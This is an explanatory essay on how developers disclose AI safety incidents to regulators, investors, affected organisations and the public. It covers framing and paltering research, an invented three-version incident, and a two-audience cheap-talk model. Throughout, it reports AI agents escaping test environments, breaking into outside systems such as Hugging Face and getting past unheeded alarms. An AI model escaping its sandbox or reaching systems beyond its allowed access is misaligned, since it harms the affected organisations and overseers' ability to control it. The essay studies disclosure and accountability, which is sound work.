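# How AI safety incidents are presented to different audiences, and what that does to credibility

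## What is disclosed after an AI safety incident, and to whom

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, acts without authorisation or escapes a safeguard, whether in testing or in use. The developer, the company that built the system, often publishes an account of what happened. The affected organisation, the outside body whose systems or data were involved, may also publish one. Regulators, independent evaluators, journalists and campaign groups then add their own. A disclosure is any statement that one of these bodies makes to outsiders about an incident or its own safety rules, and one incident usually produces several.

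In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Cases involving models from Anthropic and Google also came to light that year. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, Fischer and Presta (2026) found that no US federal law clearly required companies to report such events. Companies largely decided when and in what form to disclose an incident, and what to include.

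### Incidents, hazards and test findings

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, and the main candidates differ in how they treat harm that nearly happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drafted a definition for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Their draft defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses and damage to its reputation. An event or circumstance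 that could plausibly lead to any of these harms is a hazard, a category that includes near misses. According to the OECD's guide to the definitions, *Name it to tame it*, each jurisdiction may choose which incidents and hazards to address.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count a near miss as an incident because an event took place, even though it caused no harm. They reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system that precedes any event, such as a gap in a safeguard. An agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident under Wei and Heim's. They found no consensus on the meaning of "incident" as of July 2025 and offered theirs only as a working definition.

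Other definitions of an incident are broader or narrower. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's digest of a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, compares some of them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts any alleged harm or near-harm, even if unverified. California's law SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", such as a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents", among them deaths, serious harm to health or property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) objected that the Act leaves many terms in that definition vague or undefined.

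These differences determine who hears about an event. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Zaheed Kara noted that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, while Californian officials said that it fell short of their state's reporting threshold. The duty to report was disputed even in the EU. Fischer and Presta thought that the EU AI Act's definition arguably did not cover the break-in. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians took the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026).

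A test finding is what developers and outside evaluators record when they deliberately put a model into situations that might bring out dangerous behaviour. If a model breaks into a simulated network inside a sealed test, that is a finding, but it becomes an incident if the model reaches a real network. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a European Commission official drew roughly the same boundary. The official said the Commission will not apply the AI Act during testing, but will once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some legal experts dispute this and argue that the Act covers only models already on sale.

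The hard cases are those that occur within a company but outside a sealed test. Suppose an agent gets past a safeguard on its developer's own network and nobody outside notices. This is an incident in the broad sense, but the developer could report it as one more test result or not report it at all. The experts at The Future Society's meeting considered this a real gap, because dangerous behaviour often first appears when a company uses a model internally, where external documentation rules do not apply.

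### The documents

The public often hears first through a blog post. OpenAI (2026) published one on 21 July, under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address a security incident, and promised a technical report. On 29 July it added an update naming the outside firms checking its findings. A technical report comes later and describes the sequence of events, the causes, and the safeguards that failed. OpenAI released its report on 26 August.

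Developers also publish two kinds of document whether or not an incident has occurred. A system card is the safety report published with a model. It describes the developer's tests and what they found, so an incident during testing may appear there, perhaps months later and among many other results. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks are related to incident reports because information about new risks can lead a developer to revise its framework, as Kolt and colleagues point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Outsiders can read the new version to learn what the developer now promises, and may find dropped commitments by comparing it with the old one.

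Some accounts go to a single recipient. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the Commission's AI Office of serious incidents and possible remedies, and the Commission has published a template for the notice. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the Commission has made clear that sending a notice is not an admission of wrongdoing. A message to an affected organisation has no fixed form. Fischer and Presta report that when an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company told the government by emailing a general public inbox.

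Securities filings and testimony differ from all of these because the company doesn't set the agenda. A publicly traded company must tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, which may include little or none of the incident. An executive who testifies before a legislature or a court answers questions someone else has chosen.

### Who needs which facts

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes "noise" as information that reaches people without context, priority or clear relevance to their decisions. Relevance to a decision is a good test of an incident account, and seven audiences commonly have decisions to make after an incident.

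| Audience | Decision it must take | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisations | Which access to cut off, which systems to rebuild, whom to warn | What the AI system reached, when and by what route; whether it still has access; which data it saw or copied |
| Regulators | Whether a legal duty applies; whether to demand documents, investigate or impose a fine | Date of discovery, severity, known causes, remedies, earlier related events |
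| Investors | Whether to buy, hold or sell | Likely costs, legal exposure, delays to products, loss of customers |
| Security defenders (people who protect other organisations' networks) | Which weakness to fix first, which traces to look for | The technical method and the signs that it leaves behind |
| Researchers and other developers | Whether their own models, tests or safeguards share the fault | Test conditions, the full record of the model's actions, which safeguards failed and why |
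| Users and the public | Whether to change passwords or stop using a product; which rules to support | Whether the incident touched their data, what to do now, a plain account of the cause |
| Staff | Whether to stop or change current work; whether to raise a concern | What is on hold, which internal rules have changed, which channels protect them if they speak up |

The July break-in shows how much these needs can differ. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens (the digital keys to their accounts) and review recent activity, which is most of what a user could act on. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more detail, and one open question was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. The answer wouldn't help someone replacing a token, but it may be the most valuable fact about the incident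 for a company about to test a similar model.

Regulators use the facts differently, because they can act on what an account leaves out. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the AI Office can demand documents from a developer, which may be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation of the model.

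Disclosing some facts can also cause harm. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2026) point out that sharing information about security vulnerabilities carries risks, whereas information about safety hazards is critical to learning. A break-in by an AI agent involves both kinds of information. A description of the method can help defenders find the weakness, but it can also help attackers exploit it. This is a legitimate reason to give defenders the details early and the public a summary. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities privately, under a March 2025 agreement that allows recipients to use it only for listed safety and security purposes.

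The Forum warns that deadlines which presuppose a finished analysis of causes produce premature and unreliable reports. That is a fair point about a regulator's notice or a technical report, but a weak reason to keep an affected organisation waiting, since its staff can start checking their systems as soon as they know that an agent got in, long before anyone knows why. OpenAI eventually took a similar view in the Medicare portal case. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government and later apologised, conceding that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

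### Credibility and private records

Credibility is the extent to which an audience believes a source is competent and honest. For an incident report, competence means that the developer found out what its system did, and honesty means that it reports what it found. An incomplete report may fail on either count. If a developer reports that an agent entered one outside network when it entered two, its staff may have missed the traces of the second or found it and left it out, and the report could be worded identically in either case.

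A single disclosure can make readers think less of a company's monitoring but better of its candour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the company's August technical report, in which OpenAI disclosed that it had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. The admission gave readers reason to doubt OpenAI's monitoring, but also some reason to credit its candour, because a company gets no obvious benefit from volunteering such failures. The evidence of candour is weaker because OpenAI had already announced that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, were helping with an outside assessment, and a company that expects others to find a fault has a motive to mention it first.

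Outsiders have to reason indirectly because the best evidence is private. The developer holds the logs of an agent's commands, messages and written reasoning. An affected organisation has its own server logs, which may show that an intruder came and what it opened, but not what the agent was trying to do or where else it went. The Future Society's experts described a similar split between developers and the businesses that build on their models. They said confidentiality clauses typically keep each side from seeing the other's data, so neither can trace a fault to its origin. Investigators often cannot even establish which system was involved. The experts concluded that without records outsiders can audit, oversight depends on what companies choose to disclose.

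Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules in 2026, but Kara observed in the GovAI brief that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

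Groups that grade AI companies also rely on what the companies say about themselves. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, draws on the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI answered that it "has developed and continues to improve" its incident response programmes. Readers learn what the company claims but have little means of checking whether the programmes work.

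Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure can bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and a damaged reputation. The experts at the 2025 meeting saw no single solution. They expected purely voluntary systems to miss serious harms, punitive ones to discourage disclosure, and mandatory ones to attract thin reports that meet the requirements but offer no lessons.

Some information about AI incidents comes from outside the developer, but AI has less independent reporting than aviation does. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US regulator's database and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources. Public AI incident databases rely mostly on contributors from civil society and often lack the detail that engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Outside assessors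 have better access to the evidence, but the developer sets the terms. Kara judged that the voluntary investigations of 2026 yielded concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open.

### Many versions, one event

A developer that sent its full technical report to all seven audiences would serve researchers but fail almost everyone else. Users would not find the one instruction they need, and attackers could learn a good deal from the technical details. So even a conscientious developer ends up with several accounts of the same incident, written for different audiences or on different dates, that differ in wording, detail and order.

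However, these audiences also see accounts written for others. Regulators read the news, journalists read securities filings, and engineers at an affected organisation can check a developer's timeline against their own logs. Because the accounts are dated, anyone can compare OpenAI's post of 21 July with its report of 26 August, which describes missed warning signs and access to other third parties' systems. The update of 29 July had mentioned that access as something outside advisers were helping to check. If a fact appears only in the later account, investigators may have found it in the meantime, or the company may have known it all along. A reader would need the company's dated internal records to tell which.

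## The line between tailoring an account and misleading with it

Two accounts of the same incident can differ and both be honest. Tailoring means changing the wording, detail or order of an account to suit its audience, and most of it is ordinary good writing. But an account can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true, so checking each statement against the facts is not enough. It helps to separate five things a writer may be doing.

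Translation puts the same facts into plainer words. An engineer might report that an agent obtained credentials with read permission on a customer database, and the company might tell customers that the agent got a password and could look at their records. The customers' version is less precise, but it doesn't lead them to believe anything the engineer would call false.

Selective emphasis means stressing some true facts over others so that readers give them more weight. The account includes all the facts, but the headline, the order of the paragraphs or repetition makes some easier to notice. The choice of channel can have a similar effect. For example, OpenAI sent an email to a general inbox of the Australian government, where the responsible officials could easily have missed it.

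Selective disclosure means giving one audience a fact and withholding it from another. For example, a developer may tell an affected organisation exactly which software flaw an agent used, but tell the public only that there was a flaw.

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), the behavioural scientist Todd Rogers described a speaker who tells the truth and "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion". A writer who misleads readers with a careless but true sentence isn't paltering, because they don't do it knowingly, but their readers are just as misinformed.

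Two versions of an account contradict each other when their claims cannot both be true, for instance that an agent had access for one day and that it had access for six. A later version may correct an earlier one, and an honest writer marks the correction, but this does not excuse a contradiction between versions issued on the same day.

Choosing what to emphasise, withholding facts and paltering (misleading people with true statements) overlap. A company that palters about when it discovered a break-in usually emphasises one date and withholds another. A developer therefore has a weak defence if it argues that it only chose its emphasis, because what matters is what its readers now believe. US securities law prohibits half-truths for much the same reason.

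### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Psychologists and political scientists study these choices of presentation as framing. Some of their experiments compare two wordings of the same information, and others compare messages that raise different considerations. The distinction matters for incident reports because the two kinds of framing have different remedies.

The best-known experiment on equivalent wordings comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose A. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under Program C 400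 people would die, and under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although Programs C and D were the same as A and B.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain or loss counts for less than the one before. When outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option looks better than the gamble. When they are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the certain option looks worse. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, which is a reason to doubt that regulators or engineers are immune. However, the questions were hypothetical, and respondents had only a few lines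 of text to go on.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, describes an equivalency framing effect, in which people respond differently to two wordings of the same fact. For example, they may like an economic programme better if it results in "95% employment" than "5% unemployment". A developer faces the same choice of wording when a safeguard stops 95 of 100 escape attempts and lets five through. Neither wording is false, and a writer can avoid most of the problem by printing both numbers.

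In a subtler case, an accurate account can make a reduced risk sound like an eliminated one. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when they read that it worked in half of all cases. By analogy, "we have closed one of the two routes out of the test environment" probably reassures readers more than "we have halved the risk of another escape", even when both are accurate.

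Emphasis framing changes which considerations the reader has in mind. In one of Druckman's examples, people tend to support more government spending on the poor when the question presents it as a way for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question presents it as a cause of higher taxes. The two versions of the question aren't equivalent. Each raises a real consideration, and a reader isn't making a mistake by taking it into account.

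*Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define the problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, and a single sentence may do several of these at once. Suppose a developer attributes an agent's escape to "a misconfigured test environment". The phrase identifies a cause and implies a modest remedy, configuring the environment properly. "The model looked for a way out and found one" may describe the same event just as accurately, but it implies that the model's training needs fixing. A reader who sees only one of these descriptions is unlikely to think of the other remedy, which is why Entman considers omissions potentially as important as inclusions.

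Entman also warns journalists that scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not give readers a balanced view if everything prominent supports the other side. Similarly, a developer can include every damaging fact somewhere in a 60-page technical report and still leave most readers with a one-sided picture. But he also cautions that readers bring their own ideas, so finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced anyone.

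Neither kind of framing is manipulation by itself. Druckman collects several definitions of manipulation from other scholars: influence that rests on incorrect or biased information, that produces preferences people would not hold if they had the best available information, or that makes them act against their own interests. He points out that each is hard to apply because someone has to establish what people would have preferred in circumstances that never arose. He finds some isolated cases of incompetence in the evidence but concludes, fairly optimistically, that citizens generally used frames in a reasoned way.

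### What the paltering experiments found

Most framing studies don't consider what the speaker knows. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering, in which speakers make true statements that they know will mislead. They ran two pilot studies and six experiments, all about negotiation, and compared paltering with the better-known lies of commission and omission. In their standard example, a company's sales have grown for ten years, but it expects no growth next year. If someone asks about next year, "I expect sales to grow" is a lie by commission, while "As you know, over the last 10 years our sales have grown consistently" is a palter. Keeping quiet when the other party assumes aloud that sales will grow is a lie by omission. In the first pilot study, 100 members of the public sorted examples into these three categories and recognised palters about as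 reliably as the other two.

In the most realistic experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer, who worked for the researchers, played someone who ran a housing firm and secretly planned commercial development. When asked about these plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by stressing the firm's past ("We have only ever developed residential property before"). Sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept and answered questions about the buyer. They answered again after learning the buyer's real plans.

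| Buyer's answer | Lowest price accepted (average) | Sellers who believed that the plan was commercial | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.64 million | 92% | 5.99 |
| Palter | $46.46 million | 8% | 2.98 |
| Lie | $45.23 million | 3% | 2.32 |

Buyers who paltered misled sellers almost as much as buyers who lied, and the small differences between the two were not statistically significant. Before the truth came out, sellers trusted honest, paltering and lying buyers about equally. Afterwards, their trust fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale if the buyer had paltered and by 2.24 points if the buyer had lied. In a simpler online version, the 155 participants again trusted the palterer and the liar about equally, and both less than the honest buyer.

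Speakers judged their own misleading answers less harshly than listeners did. In an experiment with 258 people, some imagined selling a car that had twice needed a mechanic because it would not start. When the buyer asked about engine problems, they answered that it drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. Others imagined buying the car and discovering the truth. On a 1-to-7 scale combining honesty, trustworthiness and lack of deceptiveness, the sellers rated themselves 3.42 and the buyers rated them 2.49. The instructions may explain part of this gap, because the buyers' version stated outright that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts and created the opposite impression.

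A live online negotiation between 98 pairs produced a wider gap. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they misled rated it at 2.8. But buyers told to be honest also rated their own honesty higher (6.1) than their sellers did (4.6), and the extra gap due to paltering was only marginally significant (p = 0.081). The comparison is also weakened because only about half of the buyers told to be honest gave a truthful answer, and a fifth paltered without being told to. Buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more on the deals they closed, but they failed to reach a deal in 15% of cases, against 2% in the honest group. When those failures were counted, the advantage disappeared.

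It also matters whether someone has asked about the problem. In the last experiment, sellers who imagined paltering about the engine rated themselves at 2.74 if the buyer had asked about it, and at 3.41 if the buyer had asked only about dents. The paper's abstract presents this as a finding about how the targets of a palter judge it, but the participants were judging themselves. Still, the result suggests that people feel more obliged to be straightforward about something they have been asked about. A developer would presumably find paltering harder to justify, even to itself, in reply to a journalist or a regulator than in a blog post.

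An old moral distinction between lying and other deception may be one reason people palter even when it will anger the listener just as much as a lie. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* observes that some moralists have held that all lying is wrong, but none have held that all deception is. Rogers and colleagues found that people act on this distinction. They offered 550 online participants a bonus for selling an imaginary car. Among those who could either tell the truth or tell a lie that gave them an 80% chance of a sale, 55% lied. Among those who could either tell the truth or palter for only a 60% chance, 71% paltered.

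In this research's survey of 184 executives on a Harvard negotiation course, 52% reported that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, but that figure needs particular care. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors record who handled the data for this paper, three of the four answered that she took no part in collecting data for the six experiments, and the fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, did not know. The same three answered that she was involved in the survey of executives. The experiments are therefore safer evidence than the survey, although her co-author Rogers has posted the survey's data online for others to check.

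These results may carry over only partly to incident reports. The negotiations were one-off encounters over money, and the researchers chose the misleading words and always revealed the truth at the end, whereas a company chooses its own words and may never be exposed. But it seems likely that companies, like the negotiators, will judge a statement by its literal truth while their audience judges it by the impression it left. A communications team that finds every sentence in its draft accurate may sincerely believe the draft is honest, and its readers may later disagree.

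### The case for tailoring, and who does the selecting

The argument for writing several versions is that audiences have different decisions to make, and most of them can't use a full account. Any usable account must therefore leave out some details, and on this argument the selection is honest if it helps readers make their own decisions.

Some selection is unavoidable in any account, since even a writer with no agenda has to put something first, and Entman's account of framing supports this. The needs of the seven audiences also show that they make different decisions and that few of them can use a full account. That is a good reason to emphasize different facts for different audiences, but a poor reason to withhold the rest, because a developer can publish a one-page summary with a link to the full report, and anyone who distrusts the summary can check it. Withholding information needs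 some further justification, such as security or privacy.

Critics should challenge the last step, which assumes that somebody knows what decision the reader faces. In practice the developer makes that judgement about its own failure, and in doing so it also chooses which facts count as relevant. A developer could treat members of the public purely as users who must decide whether to change a password, in which case a short notice would be enough and earlier escapes would be irrelevant. But the same people are also voters who form opinions about how to regulate AI, and for that purpose the earlier escapes may be the most important fact.

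This objection applies even to writers acting in good faith, because the paltering experiments suggest that people with something to gain judge their own true statements leniently. Handing the selection to somebody else wouldn't help much, since an affected organisation may want to play down its weak security, and a campaign group may want the incident to look as alarming as possible. It is more promising to accept that interested parties will write the accounts, and to use tests that other people can apply to them.

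Three questions help distinguish a tailored account from a misleading one. Is each sentence true? Would readers of the different versions answer the key questions the same way? Would seeing another audience's version change a reader's decision?

### One invented incident in three versions

Everything in this example is invented. Larkspur develops AI agents and Moorgate runs medical clinics. By 12 May, Larkspur's staff have established eight facts about an incident, and that day the company sends three accounts of it.

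The message to Moorgate reads: "An AI agent from our tests had access to your appointments server from 4 to 10 May. An alarm went off on 4 May, but we did not read it until 10 May. The agent opened 2,000 records and copied 40 to our machines. We have found no sign that anyone else saw the copies. It came in through a flaw in your file-transfer program. There is no fix yet, so please disconnect the program now."

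The public post reads: "On 4 May, during a test, one of our agents left its test environment and entered an outside organisation's server. Our automatic monitoring raised an alarm the same day. The agent copied some records, and we have found no sign that anyone else saw the copies. We have stopped all tests of this kind."

The letter to investors reads: "In May an agent escaped from one of our test environments, as another had in February, and this time it entered an outside organisation's server. We have stopped all tests of this kind and expect to release our next product three months late."

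| Fact | Moorgate | Public | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. On 4 May an agent left its test environment and entered a Moorgate server | Yes | Yes, without the name | Yes, without the name or exact date |
| 2. It had access until 10 May | Yes | No | No |
| 3. It opened 2,000 appointment records and copied 40 | Yes | In part | No |
| 4. Larkspur found no sign that anyone else saw the copies | Yes | Yes | No |
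| 5. An alarm went off on 4 May, but nobody read it until 10 May | Yes | First half only | No |
| 6. The agent used a flaw in a common file-transfer program, for which there was no fix | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Another agent had escaped from the same environment in February, without reaching any outside organisation | No | No | Yes |
| 8. Larkspur stopped tests of this kind and expected a three-month delay to its next product | No | First half only | Yes |

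Every sentence in the three accounts is accurate and the accounts don't contradict each other, so a lawyer who checked only for false statements would approve all three.

One key question is when Larkspur found out about the break-in. Moorgate's staff would answer 10 May, and investors would say they couldn't tell. Most readers of the public post would answer 4 May, six days too early, because people naturally assume that a company knows about its own alarms. If Larkspur's writers foresaw this mistake, the sentence about the alarm is a palter. Even if they didn't, it needs correcting, and adding "but nobody read it until 10 May" would be enough.

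A wrong answer is worse than no answer, because a reader who knows that a fact is missing can ask for it. Investors don't know how long the agent had access, but their letter doesn't suggest that it was brief. A company could test a draft before publication by giving it to a few people who know nothing about the incident and asking them what happened. Rogers and colleagues did essentially this in their online negotiation, when they asked sellers afterwards what they thought the buyer planned to do with the land. In the paltering group, 83% wrongly expected housing, compared with 38% in the honest group.

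An account can also mislead by omitting a fact that would change what its readers do. Suppose someone at Moorgate sees the letter to investors and learns of the February escape. Larkspur believes the earlier agent reached no outside organisation, but Moorgate's security staff would probably want to check their own logs back to February, and its managers might reconsider any dealings with Larkspur. The escape therefore belonged in Moorgate's version. An investor who saw the message to Moorgate might also reconsider their investment, because an unread alarm and copied medical appointments both raise the likely legal costs. Few members of the public would act differently if they knew a product would be three months late, so Larkspur can reasonably leave the delay out of its post.

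These tests have weaknesses. If Larkspur chooses the key questions, it may avoid the awkward ones, so the list should come from outside the company or at least exist before the incident. The decision test can also raise false alarms. In the disease experiment, the share of people who chose the certain option fell by 50 percentage points without any change in the facts. If a reader decides differently after seeing another version, it is worth checking whether a missing fact or only the wording caused the change.

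### Withholding for security or privacy

Larkspur's silence about the file-transfer program also fails the decision test. Thousands of other organisations may run the same program, and many would disconnect it at once if they saw the message to Moorgate. But a public warning would also reach attackers before any fix existed, so Larkspur may be right to withhold even a decisive fact. Outsiders need a test that can distinguish such a case from a convenient excuse.

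Sissela Bok, who taught ethics at Harvard's medical school, proposed such a test for lies. The University of Arkansas' *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* sets out a version for counsellors. They should first look for a truthful alternative and lie only as a last resort, then weigh the moral arguments for and against the lie in the specific situation. Finally, they should apply the test of publicity by asking how the public would react if it knew about their choice to lie and the circumstances. According to EBSCO's summary of her book, Bok examined confidentiality as one of the common justifications for lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses a related test of Immanuel Kant's under the heading of hypothetical publicity. A person can apply such a hypothetical test without publishing anything.

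Bok's test concerns lies, but it also works for withholding if one applies it to the rule for withholding and keeps the fact itself secret. Larkspur could announce: "When an incident exposes a flaw that has no fix, we tell the program's maker and the affected organisation at once, and we publish the details when a fix is ready or after 90 days, whichever comes first." People who run the program could mostly accept this, since they too benefit when attackers don't learn of flaws early. A different rule would explain the omission of the February escape: "We do not mention earlier escapes to the organisations we break into, because they might lose confidence in us." Nobody at Larkspur would publish that rule, because it works only as long as its victims don't know about it.

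Philosophers disagree about how much weight publicity deserves. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual arguments for requiring moral theories to meet a publicity condition fail. He is writing about moral theory in general, but someone could borrow the idea to claim that a company may sometimes do the most good by following a policy it could never announce. That may occasionally be true, but it is a poor defence for a developer, because the developer benefits from the secrecy and outsiders cannot check whether anyone else does.

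Even an announced rule leaves some people worse off. During those 90 days, a hospital that runs the flawed program remains exposed, and if an AI agent could find the flaw, a criminal might too. The hospital could probably accept a short delay in exchange for a system that usually protects it, but it could hardly accept an open-ended delay or one that continued after attacks had begun. Larkspur can also reduce the harm by giving security defenders the details in confidence, and by stating in its public post that it is withholding a technical detail and when it will release it, so that readers know the post is incomplete.

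Privacy justifies withholding some details of an incident, but companies may be tempted to use it to withhold more. Moorgate's patients have good reason to want their names and appointments kept out of every public version, and Moorgate may reasonably ask not to be named until it has contacted them. But publishing the number of records and the six days of access would identify no one, so if Larkspur left those figures out of its post and cited patient privacy, the explanation would itself be a palter.

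## Why a second audience changes what a speaker can credibly say

An honest account of an AI safety incident is of little use if its readers have no reason to believe it. Outsiders usually can't check the developer's logs, and they know that the developer has a stake in how they react. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that nobody can check them and the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Whether an audience can believe such a statement depends partly on who else hears it.

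Cheap talk can still be informative. Rahman (2012), in *A Review of Firms' Voluntary Disclosure Decisions*, gives the example of a shop that advertises its opening hours. Customers can believe the advertisement because the shop also wants them to come when it is open. Cheap talk stops being informative when a speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. A developer that always wants its investors to stay calm will call every incident minor, so investors learn nothing when it calls one minor.

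### The two-audience model

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a speaker who knows which of two states is true and addresses two audiences who don't. For an incident report, the speaker is the developer, and the two states are that the incident was serious or that it was minor. Each audience chooses between two actions, one suited to a serious incident and the other to a minor one. Investors, for example, might sell or hold their shares. Each audience cares only about the truth and its own action, and the developer's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience.

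Let v1 be what the developer gains in a serious incident if the first audience believes the truth rather than the opposite, and let v2 be the same gain in a minor incident. Let w1 and w2 be the developer's corresponding gains from what the second audience believes. A negative value means the developer prefers the audience to be wrong.

Suppose the developer speaks privately to the first audience, which believes what it says. The developer gets v1 for telling the truth about a serious incident, v2 for telling the truth about a minor one, and zero for lying about either. It therefore has no reason to lie if v1 and v2 are both at least zero. Both conditions must hold, because a developer that would lie about one kind of incident would say the same thing about both, and the audience would learn nothing. Likewise, a private message to the second audience is credible if w1 and w2 are both at least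 zero.

In public, both audiences hear the same statement, so a lie misleads both. The developer therefore considers the total across the two audiences, and the truth is credible if v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 are both at least zero. A developer that would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public, since two non-negative numbers can't have a negative sum. A developer that would not be honest with one of the audiences in private may still be honest in public, because a large positive number can outweigh a negative one.

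Under these conditions an audience could believe the truth, but it may not. Farrell and Gibbons point out that there is always another equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone), where the audience ignores the developer and the developer has no reason to say anything informative.

They distinguish five cases, illustrated below with invented numbers. The first number in each pair is the developer's gain from being believed when an incident is serious, and the second is its gain from being believed when the incident is minor.

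| Case | First audience (v1, v2) | Second audience (w1, w2) | Public totals | Where the truth is credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 3 | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 2 | −2, 3 | 1, 5 | In private with the first audience, and in public |
| Subversion | 3, 2 | −5, 3 | −2, 5 | Only in private with the first audience |
| Mutual discipline | −2, 3 | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | Only in public |
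| No communication | −2, 3 | −1, 2 | −3, 5 | Nowhere |

Suppose the first audience is an affected organisation and the second is the developer's investors. The developer wants the affected organisation to know the truth, because a needless shutdown and a missed intrusion would both cause trouble. It wants investors to think that every incident is minor. If it gains 2 by fooling investors about a serious incident but loses 3 by fooling the affected organisation, lying publicly leaves it worse off. Under this one-sided discipline, investors can believe a public statement that they would have to ignore if they heard it in private.

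If fooling investors is worth 5 to the developer, the presence of the same affected organisation is no longer enough to keep the developer honest in public. Having investors in the audience makes the statement useless to the organisation, which could have believed it in private, and investors gain nothing from the organisation's presence. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that people may write less honest references if the person described will read them, and that heads of state might only posture if they negotiated entirely in public. So a private briefing after an incident isn't in itself a sign of bad faith, and it may be the only setting in which the developer has no reason to lie.

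### Opposite temptations

Under mutual discipline, the developer would lie to either audience in private but tell the truth to both in public. Now suppose the first audience is investors and the second is an official whose support the developer wants, such as public money for defences against dangerous AI systems. The developer wants investors to think any incident is minor and the official to think it is serious. OpenAI has faced accusations of both underplaying and overstating an incident, although these don't establish what the company wanted. The following numbers for this case are invented.

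| True state | Gain from being believed by investors | Gain from being believed by the official | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Minor | 3 | −1 | 2 |

In private, the developer would understate a serious incident to investors, because it gains 2 if they think the incident is minor. It would overstate a minor incident to the official, because it gains 1 if the official thinks the incident is serious. Both audiences can work this out, so neither private message is credible.

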